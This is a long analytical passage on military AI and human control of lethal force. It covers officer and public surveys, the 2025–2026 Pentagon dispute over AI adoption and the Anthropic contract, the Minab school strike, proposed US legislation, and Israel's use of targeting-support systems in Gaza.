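Finland has a long border with Russia and joined NATO in 2023. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. Of those invited, 69 percent took part, a good rate for such a survey. The 134 respondents had typically served for ten to fifteen years.

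One statement was that advanced AI could run precisely limited military operations by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers objected in their written comments that a person must remain responsible for lethal force. Some, however, thought AI could give the order when there was practically no alternative anyway, and some would let it command other machines but not people.

The officers were also asked whether AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025 most answers favored using AI as widely as possible, a marked change from the earlier survey. Several officers argued that limits would only help an enemy who ignored them. The two surveys went to different classes, so the change may partly reflect who took the course. Mononen and Pulkka's *Perceptions of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, 21st-Century skills, and Their Learning Methods*,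 a smaller study of 48 officers on the Finnish course, also found that the officers rated AI the most useful of the emerging technologies on NATO's list.

Turunen and Keinonen summarize the officers' main condition as a human on the loop, although some officers wrote about people "in the loop". They also argue that a commander who decides to use an AI-operated weapon has made a human decision. American diplomats argue similarly about "human judgement". An officer in this survey could therefore insist on human decision-making and still approve of an autonomous weapon.

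Turunen and Keinonen say that American officers, like Finnish ones, saw enemies' use of AI as a main reason to develop it. Lushenko's experiment gives this claim little support, since the officers' trust in the technology did not depend on which other countries used it. But an officer can think a weapon is necessary without trusting it, and the Finnish officers were thinking of an enemy that borders their country.

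### Wrong advice from a machine

Keeping a person in the loop is useful only if the person sometimes disagrees with the machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had some university education.

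The participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers also varied whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still in training.

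The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were an estimated 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and background in AI.

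The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In separate questions, cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

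Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they could not test this directly. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft, compared with the public's 52 percent. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also did the task three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot and seen it make things up.

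The study reports that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure calls for more caution than the result on wrong advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, and the AI advised in about 44 percent of rounds, which gives roughly 520 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice. The result on wrong advice does not have this problem, because a cadet can switch to the wrong answer only after starting with the right one.

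The experiment measured what people did, so it is better evidence about conduct than a question about trust. But the cadets worked for only about 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit, and were not under fire. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also trained soldiers, and they had learned to trust their system too much. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an army could order its operators to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justified. In that case, training individual officers to be skeptical would not help much.

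### Hawkish voters

Most research on hawks and military AI has surveyed the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

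The survey measured hawkishness with four statements, for example that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests. More hawkish people were more supportive of military AI. After the researchers accounted for other attitudes, each extra point on the seven-point hawkishness scale went with 0.17 points more support, averaged over the six uses. Someone at the hawkish end would therefore score about one point higher on support than an otherwise similar person at the other end. A belief that AI benefits society was more strongly associated with support, at 0.45 points for each point on its scale.

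This only loosely fits the idea that hawks want fewer limits on weapons. Five of the six uses either kept a person in the decision or did not involve lethal force. A hawk could have liked all five and still wanted a person to approve every killing. Jungherr and colleagues do not give a separate figure for hawks' views of the sixth use, which matters most here.

That sixth use was the least popular in every country. Average support for it fell below the neutral point of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses together, but it predicted opposition to this one. The wording probably raised support, since it described the autonomous system as a defense.

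Wording makes a large difference in these surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American experiment in which 61 percent supported autonomous weapons that protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives. Only 41 percent supported them when they were offensive and no more effective. In another experiment, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, people responded to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, but it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

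Surveys of voters also can't show what legislators or presidents think, though voters' opinions may influence both. A hawkish voter can approve of an autonomous weapon in a survey and forget about it, but a senator who votes to fund one may have to explain its mistakes at the next election, and a president has still more to lose.

### Officers and politicians side by side

No published study appears to have asked operational commanders and elected politicians the same questions about autonomous weapons. The closest is an Army-funded online survey from 2007, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* by Moshkina and Arkin, two robotics researchers at Georgia Tech. Of the 430 people who completed it, 127 said they had military experience and 69 said they had policymaking experience, with some reporting both.

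| Question | Military experience | Policymaking experience | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept autonomous robots, averaged over several military roles | 55% | 62% | 43% |
| Accept them in situations that involve taking human life | 44% | 45% | 25% |
| See risk to civilians as a significant concern | 58% | 74% | 67% |
| Think a robot may refuse an unethical order | 60% | 49% | 66% |

Policymakers were a little more willing than people with military experience to use autonomous robots in general, as the common view would predict, but the gap disappeared when the question was about taking human life. Policymakers were also more worried about civilians, contrary to the common view.

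These differences are hard to interpret. Participants chose to take part, often after reading about the survey in a magazine. Anyone who said they had policymaking experience counted as a policymaker, and "military experience" might mean a career in command or two years as a conscript. With 69 people in one group and 127 in the other, a seven-point gap could easily arise by chance even in a random sample.

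The researchers did try to reach elected politicians. They emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied.

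## The Pentagon's dispute over military AI, January 2025 to December 2026

No published survey compares commanders with elected politicians on autonomous weapons, but both groups had to take public positions in 2025 and 2026. President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026, counts as an elected hawk. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, is an appointee who carried out his policy. They began by loosening limits on commanders, then pushed the armed forces to adopt AI as fast as possible. In May 2026 a senior admiral urged caution, and some reporters contrasted his speech with Hegseth's policy. Both men said publicly that people should make the decision to kill, and they differed more over testing and how quickly to adopt AI.

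### Lawyers, civilian-harm staff and "stupid rules"

In his first year, Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly accusing them of misconduct, and replaced the top uniformed lawyers (judge advocates general) of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Human Rights Watch (2026) also criticized him for abolishing "civilian environment teams" and other measures to limit harm to civilians during operations.

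Military lawyers advise commanders on strikes and review new weapons. A lawyer whose superiors lost their jobs without explanation has some reason to avoid saying no, though the removals do not prove that the remaining lawyers give worse advice. Civilian-harm staff can, for example, warn a commander that a building on the target list is now a clinic. Without them, mistaken attacks are probably more likely, whether a person or a machine fires. Human Rights Watch planned to assess whether the changes unlawfully increased the danger to civilians, but it did not claim to have measured any such effect.

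At the end of September 2025, Hegseth gathered the country's generals and admirals at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. He told them that American forces don't fight with "stupid rules of engagement" and promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters".

The audience included the combatant commanders, whose headquarters write the rules of engagement for each region. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, as many as nine levels of command may add detail to the standing rules before they reach a soldier. Hegseth had served as a junior infantry officer, and his critic at Just Security thought he still saw the rules from that position, as a card of unexplained orders. Sergeants and captains in Afghanistan had complained about McChrystal's directive in much the same way. Hegseth was therefore taking the side of junior troops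 against rules that generals had often written.

In those remarks he attacked limits on commanders and their troops, but he did not propose letting a weapon choose its own targets. The speech fits the idea that hawks want fewer limits on force than commanders do, but it shows only the hawks' side, and serving generals could hardly argue with the secretary in public. Just Security quoted a memo Mattis wrote as defense secretary in 2018 and 2023 remarks by retired Admiral William McRaven, who oversaw the bin Laden raid, to show that senior military men valued discipline and the rules.

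### The January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent senior officials and combatant commanders a six-page strategy for making the Department of War, as the administration now called the Defense Department, an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He started seven projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The rest cover simulation, intelligence and office work. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and warned that exercises without meaningful use of AI might lose funding.

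Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In terms of the earlier inequality, he was claiming that the value of speed exceeds the expected harm from mistakes. He applied this claim to the whole department, without distinguishing software that processes invoices from software that picks targets.

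The memo's best-known demand was that officials put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. AI companies usually forbid some uses of their models, and Hegseth wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. No American law bans autonomous weapons as such, so a company that accepted the clause could not keep its model out of them.

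Some critics read more into the memo than its text supports. The unclassified text mentions neither the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force nor Directive 3000.09, which remained in effect. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) nevertheless said that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate covers data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and other policies that slow fielding. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among these blockers, but the memo discusses responsible AI in a separate passage. That passage rejects "utopian idealism", but it deals with diversity programs, ideological bias in models and companies' restrictions on use.

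The memo could still weaken the directive indirectly. Hegseth told the department's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo, and the Arms Control Association read this kind of language as implying that earlier restraints would be reviewed. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because the directive isn't a statute, the board might be able to waive parts of it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the board. Under the directive, the holder of his post is also one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Michael therefore has to judge whether a weapon is ready while leading an effort to remove obstacles to its development.

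### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and had a $200 million defense contract, refused the new terms, insisting on keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Hegseth ordered officials to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to MeriTalk, the label stops defense contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon work. OpenAI, a competitor, soon signed a deal allowing "any lawful use".

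Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In late August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process. The judge pointed out that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which made the fear of sabotage hard to believe (*Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order*, 2026). But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation under the other statute by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the contract allowed. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering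 further review, and Axios expected the government to appeal the California judgment (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The dispute was between a company and political leaders, so it shows little about what commanders wanted.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's order against Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, is a decision-support system rather than a weapon.

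A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once, and some of the work may have been done before the war. If each target needed ten minutes of one person's attention, the total would be about 167 hours, or seven people working at any given time. At two hours per target, it would take more than 80 people. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that people were approving strikes blindly. But careful checking would have required a large staff, and the public does not know how large the staff was or how much time each person had.

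The military also used AI for routine work. In May, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the Air Force's special operations forces, testified in Congress that his forces had used AI "bots" during the war to turn top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds. This made the intelligence easier for drone operators to get, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*.

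Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek puts the number of children killed at about 120. According to NOTUS, American forces struck the school by mistake because it was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. American officials have told reporters that people also ignored warnings and relied too much on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault.

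Several important facts are still unknown:

- whether software or a person first proposed the school as a target;
- who approved the strike, and what that person saw;
- whether anyone had newer images that showed a school;
- whether Claude had any part in it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know the answer to the last question, according to The Next Web (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

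The right remedy depends on the missing facts. If the only fault was an old database entry, a careful officer relying on it could have approved the strike too, much as several officials in 1999 approved the building that turned out to be the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The remedy would then be better data rather than another approval. If someone had a warning and trusted the software instead, the cause was closer to automation bias, and more time or better training might have saved the school. Nothing made public so far suggests that a weapon selected the school by itself.

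Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### What Admiral Bradley said

On May 19, 2026, a moderator at a special operations conference in Tampa asked Admiral Frank Bradley about using AI to find targets and called it a possible "holy grail". Bradley heads Special Operations Command, a combatant command, and reports to Hegseth.

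His answer was more favorable to AI than the headlines suggested. He said AI was already making his forces more efficient, and he believed that AI on board a weapon could one day pick targets, although very few systems in use did so yet. He wanted recruits who were lethal and good with software. But he also asked for "a bit of a reality check" (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*). He wanted a human always in the loop because machines cannot be held accountable, and because whoever decides to kill must be confident that the weapon will hit the intended target. He said his command tests its AI tools before using them, and that no algorithm can foresee every surprise in war.

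Bradley explained what he meant by confidence by comparing AI to older weapons. He began with a stone from a sling, whose thrower had to trust that it would hit the intended target, and went on to the machine gun, the Tomahawk missile and drones guided by AI. The comparison leaves some doubt about how strict his rule is, because nobody approves a stone's flight after it leaves the sling. A commander who sent an autonomous drone into an area full of enemy tanks, after months of successful tests, might be as confident as the stone thrower. But the drone would not have a human in the loop in the strict sense, because no one would approve each engagement. Bradley may have meant the strict rule or something closer to the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

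Wanting to keep people in charge is also not the same as wanting less killing. In December 2025 the White House said that Bradley had ordered a second strike on a boat in the Caribbean that September, after the first left survivors, and defended his order as lawful. Critics of the strike were objecting to a person's decision.

### How far apart were they?

Asked about autonomous weapons, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the armed forces ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. The official attributed the human-in-the-loop rule to Directive 3000.09, but the directive contains no such rule, so the department was publicly claiming a stricter limit on weapons than the one it had. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had explained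 before the 2023 revision that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy.

| Issue | Bradley | Hegseth and his department |
|---|---|---|
| AI to find targets | Yes, if commanders can trust it | Yes, as soon as possible |
| Decision to kill | Always a human in the loop | A human in the loop for critical decisions |
| Responsibility for mistakes | A person, because machines can't be accountable | The operator and the chain of command |
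| Testing | Keep current trials and standards | Remove whatever slows testing and fielding |
| Fully autonomous weapons later | Apparently ruled out | Left open, if lawful |

The disagreements are in the last two rows. Hegseth's wording on testing is ambiguous. Removing "blockers" to testing and certification could mean hiring more testers so that the tests finish sooner, which Bradley would probably welcome, or doing fewer tests.

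On autonomous weapons, the department would not promise a company that it would never use them, while Bradley said there would "always" be a human in the loop. Even this contrast is smaller than it looks, because a combatant commander can't bind future presidents, and the directive has permitted autonomous weapons since 2012. Michael has also described a middle position. The Pentagon was working on procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk, according to OffSeq's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, a repost of a SecurityWeek story. This resembles the earlier inequality, under which a person can reasonably require approval for attacks on trucks but waive it for missiles about to hit a ship.

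Other serving leaders did not clearly take either side. Conley praised AI for sharing intelligence faster. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the senior enlisted member of Bradley's command, saw it mainly as a tool for administrative tasks. Earlier in the year, commanders had told Schogol that AI should speed up the kill chain without controlling it. In these reports, none of them called for removing people from lethal decisions. However, Conley, Krogman and Bradley all belong to special operations, and a serving officer who wanted autonomous weapons without human approval, or who thought Hegseth was reckless, would have had good reasons not to tell a reporter.

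SecurityWeek quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who studies military AI, as saying that commanders want their missions to succeed, so they want to strike many targets and also to avoid hitting friendly troops and civilians. A commander with both aims can support Hegseth's push for AI while insisting on tests.

### Trump orders a new directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and directed agencies to adopt commercial AI without unnecessary barriers. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that.

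*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. That may be right, but Trump did not say which parts of the directive should change. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and that people can monitor and correct. It does not require a person to approve each attack. A human on the loop would satisfy it, and so might a human who checks the results afterward and adjusts the software. Trump also criticizes rival countries in the memorandum for using military AI with little regard for human oversight, which suggests that he does not plan to abandon oversight altogether.

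Several passages make more sense as a response to Anthropic. Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

The new directive was due on September 3. By the start of December the Pentagon had not published one, and the 2023 version was still the latest public text. The department may have finished a draft, and Trump separately ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues. But nobody outside the department can yet compare the old limits on weapons with the new ones, so arguments about how Trump's order affected human control are still guesses.

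Michael Horowitz, who had been responsible for the 2023 revision, was not especially worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to care whether their weapons were reliable. But he wanted Congress to legislate the human role in decisions about force, because the department's leaders can end a directive whenever they want.

### Congress and the limits on weapons

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, was more worried than Horowitz. In his letter to Hegseth of June 12, Gallego argued that hasty changes could get American troops killed by their own weapons. He also raised a less discussed danger, that a single bad accident could persuade an ally to close the bases and air routes that American forces depend on. An enemy might therefore try to trick an autonomous weapon into killing the ally's civilians.

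Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this, whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone office, had staff assigned to civilian harm. He sent a copy to the group's director in care of Bradley's command. He wanted answers by June 26 and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he wrote. He told NOTUS that if AI makes it easier to kill people, it also makes it easier to go to war. Critics had the same worry about cruise missiles and Obama's drones.

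The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its draft of the annual defense bill two days before Gallego's letter. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process and its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also define the phrase more fully than the Pentagon has. Autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough information to monitor the weapon;
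- a way to intervene or stop an attack, and to take manual control if something fails;
- records of how the weapon selected its targets.

The senators' draft would require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it also encourages the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its rules describe a human on the loop, so an operator who can stop a drone would satisfy them without approving any of its shots. The Pentagon says its own policy always keeps a human in the loop, which is a stricter standard than the one the senators proposed.

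The text came mostly from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Some of those Republicans favor a larger and more aggressive military but still agreed to legal limits on its AI, which complicates the idea that hawks want fewer limits on weapons. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, stressed how hard the limits would be to write. He told NOTUS that any policy might be out of date within six months and had to take account of what enemies were building.

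Several problems could limit the bill's effect. It would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the administration's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. Unless Congress passes these rules, the department can change its human-judgment policy on its own.

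### A new four-star command

On September 30, 2026, again at Quantico, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, led by a four-star officer. Hegseth compared cheap drones to the longbows with which a smaller English army beat French knights at Agincourt in 1415, and the planning team is called Project Agincourt.

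The leaders of the Autonomous Warfare Command report directly to Hegseth. Owen West, the chief executive, is a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer, is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed vessels and aircraft. In October, Hegseth said each service would set up its own branch of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

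In a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), West and Strasiser set out a timetable for the command. They planned to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1. They also had to consult Congress by the end of December, because a new combatant command with its own purchasing authority needs legislation. If Congress did not act, they wrote, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers. The Senate committee's defense bill also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the idea has support beyond the administration.

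The command's name is somewhat misleading, because its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, many of which a person can fly by remote control. A cheap drone with a pilot watching its camera has a human in the loop, just as a Reaper does. The command could buy a hundred thousand such drones without allowing any of them to choose a target.

The command may still change officers' incentives. Air Force pilots once had reason to protect crewed aircraft because their careers depended on them. West and Strasiser want the services to create career fields for robotics, which would make some officers' promotions depend on drones. An operational commander will lead the command, with a large stake in the drones' success and responsibility for their mistakes. That officer's advice on human approval would be unusually interesting evidence, particularly if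 it differed from what Hegseth wanted to hear.

### The case for moving fast

The administration bases its argument on the threat from enemy forces. Michael has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and that the department had used too little AI in the past. If China's forces can find and hit targets in minutes while American forces take hours, careful American procedures may not save anyone. Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to defenses against drones. In October a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026) that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

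This argument conflates the speed of adopting software with the speed of firing. Hegseth's memo is almost entirely about adoption. A force can install a new model within a month and still have a person approve every strike, as American forces reportedly did in Iran. Faster adoption is useful even if the human stays in the loop. Removing the human needs a separate reason, such as a missile that arrives too quickly for a person to respond or a jammed radio link.

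Bradley and Hegseth could also disagree about adoption without either of them being careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current targeting software misidentifies 4 targets in every 100. A new version misidentifies only 2 if it works properly, but 14 if it contains a hidden flaw that three months of testing would find. If p is the chance of such a flaw, fielding the new version at once gives an expected error rate of

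2(1 − p) + 14p = 2 + 12p

in every 100. That is lower than 4 as long as p is below one in six. At a 10 percent chance of a flaw, the new version would misidentify an average of 96 targets out of the 3,000 that analysts might handle in those three months, against 120 for the old one, and waiting would cost lives. At a 30 percent chance, the figure is 168, and testing first would be much safer. Hegseth's claim about speed holds if hidden flaws are rare or testing takes a long time. Bradley's emphasis on testing makes sense if flaws are common, and his remark that no algorithm can predict every surprise suggests that he thinks they are. The armed forces could partly settle this by recording how often tests find serious flaws, which the Senate's proposed database of failures might help them do.

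The administration's most sympathetic argument is that it is protecting troops. A soldier is in danger if his targeting software stops working because a company objects to the mission. Trump's memorandum tries to prevent that, and its rule would be sensible even under a president who wanted strict human control of weapons. Hegseth's complaint about rules of engagement also comes from concern for troops' safety, as did many of the complaints from Afghanistan. But hastily fielded weapons can endanger troops too, as Gallego pointed out and as the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 showed.

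NSPM-11 adds that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If so, Δp would be negative and human approval might sometimes add mistakes. The Minab strike is a reason to want evidence first, although one disaster can't show whether AI raised or lowered the overall number of wrong targets in Iran.

The administration also appealed to civilian authority over the military. When the appeals court in Washington refused in April to pause Anthropic's designation, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). The judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. Feaver's argument that elected leaders have a right to be wrong supports Blanche, since voters can remove a president who fights badly but cannot vote out the head of an AI company. But Anthropic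 was free to refuse a contract, whether or not its view of autonomous weapons was correct.

Congress also has civilian authority over the armed forces and makes rules for them. Officers must obey a lawful order to use an autonomous weapon, but Congress can decide beforehand which orders are lawful. If it required human approval for each lethal engagement, "any lawful use" in Hegseth's contracts would no longer include a drone that kills without that approval, even if the wording of the contracts stayed the same.

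## Israel, Ukraine and China, 2022 to 2026

American politicians and officers have argued about human control while fighting mostly far from home. Israel and Ukraine are also democracies, but their recent wars began with attacks on their own territory. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and it has no elected hawks because its leaders do not face competitive elections. If the common view held everywhere, Israeli and Ukrainian commanders would have insisted on human approval while politicians wanted less of it. Neither country clearly fits that view, and Israel is the strongest counterexample because its army reportedly loosened the limits itself.

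### The order of October 7

Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and killed about 1,200 people. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leaders issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each air strike, as Kingsley (2024) reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation. Officers could now bomb rank-and-file militants at home with their families. Before that, according to The Jerusalem Post, the army had attacked such men only when they were alone outside.

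The army also dropped a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn summarizing the investigation. This change may have mattered as much as the first, because a limit per strike does not cap the daily total. A hundred strikes in a day could endanger 2,000 people without any officer breaking the per-strike limit.

Country News reported that the Times spoke to more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets. According to The Forward, the army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently followed the law, and said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. The army therefore confirmed the change, but the details of the order come from the Times.

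### Twenty seconds per target

The reports about AI in Gaza rest on fewer witnesses. They describe three decision-support systems. According to The Conversation, Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings to bomb, Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they return home. None of the three fires a weapon, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

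The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, in April 2024. His account relied on six intelligence officers, who said the system had marked up to 37,000 people at its peak, according to a commentary from Utrecht University. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind them, according to Longreads (2024). One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another, whom Common Dreams identifies as B., described a check of a few seconds.

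The army denied that machines were making the decisions, saying the software's output was only advisory and people still made the key choices about targets, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The column also cites +972's figure of 10 percent for Lavender's error rate.

The army and the six officers could both be telling the truth, because a person can make the final decision after hardly any checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 people on a list are there by mistake, and that 90 of those 100 are men. An officer who checks only the target's sex removes the ten women and leaves 90 mistakes among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 9.

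Lack of time does not fully explain such a short check. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the names would take about 6,200 hours, or about four weeks for 40 officers. The army might have had only minutes to strike someone who had just come home, but it could have checked days earlier whether he was a militant. This estimate is rough, because the names changed over time and the army did not bomb everyone on the list, but it suggests that the army could have checked more carefully if its leaders had wanted to.

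### An army that loosened its own limits

Before the war, at least one senior Israeli officer had wanted targets approved faster. In 2021 a "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book in English proposing a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war and relieve a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving them. Abraham identified Y.S. as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, according to the extract in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024).

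This is evidence against the second part of the common view, that commanders want a person to approve lethal force. The army kept a person in the loop, but if the six officers are right, it required little of that person. The reports are weaker evidence about the first part, that elected hawks want fewer limits than commanders do. They show only that the order came from military leaders, and Israel's ministers may have wanted limits as loose as the army's, or looser.

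The army had just failed to protect the country, so its officers probably had more to fear from letting a Hamas fighter escape than from killing his neighbors. The order also gave officers some protection from blame, since a strike expected to kill 15 civilians was within the limit. Palestinian civilians suffered the harm from mistakes. Airwars, a conflict monitor in London, says on its page about the Times investigation that it documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

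Stanley McChrystal made the opposite choice in Afghanistan, where he was also fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. But he thought he would lose the war if Afghans turned against his troops. Israel's army was trying to destroy Hamas, and it had less reason to believe that its success depended on the goodwill of people in Gaza. Generals in both wars may have set the limits they thought would help them win.

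### A minister against the generals?

In Ukraine the best-known advocate of autonomous weapons was a politician, Mykhailo Fedorov. While he was digital minister, his ministry published a non-binding white paper whose stated aims were to leave military AI unrestricted and to comply with international law. He became defense minister at the start of 2026 and said Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. He wanted operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual goal.

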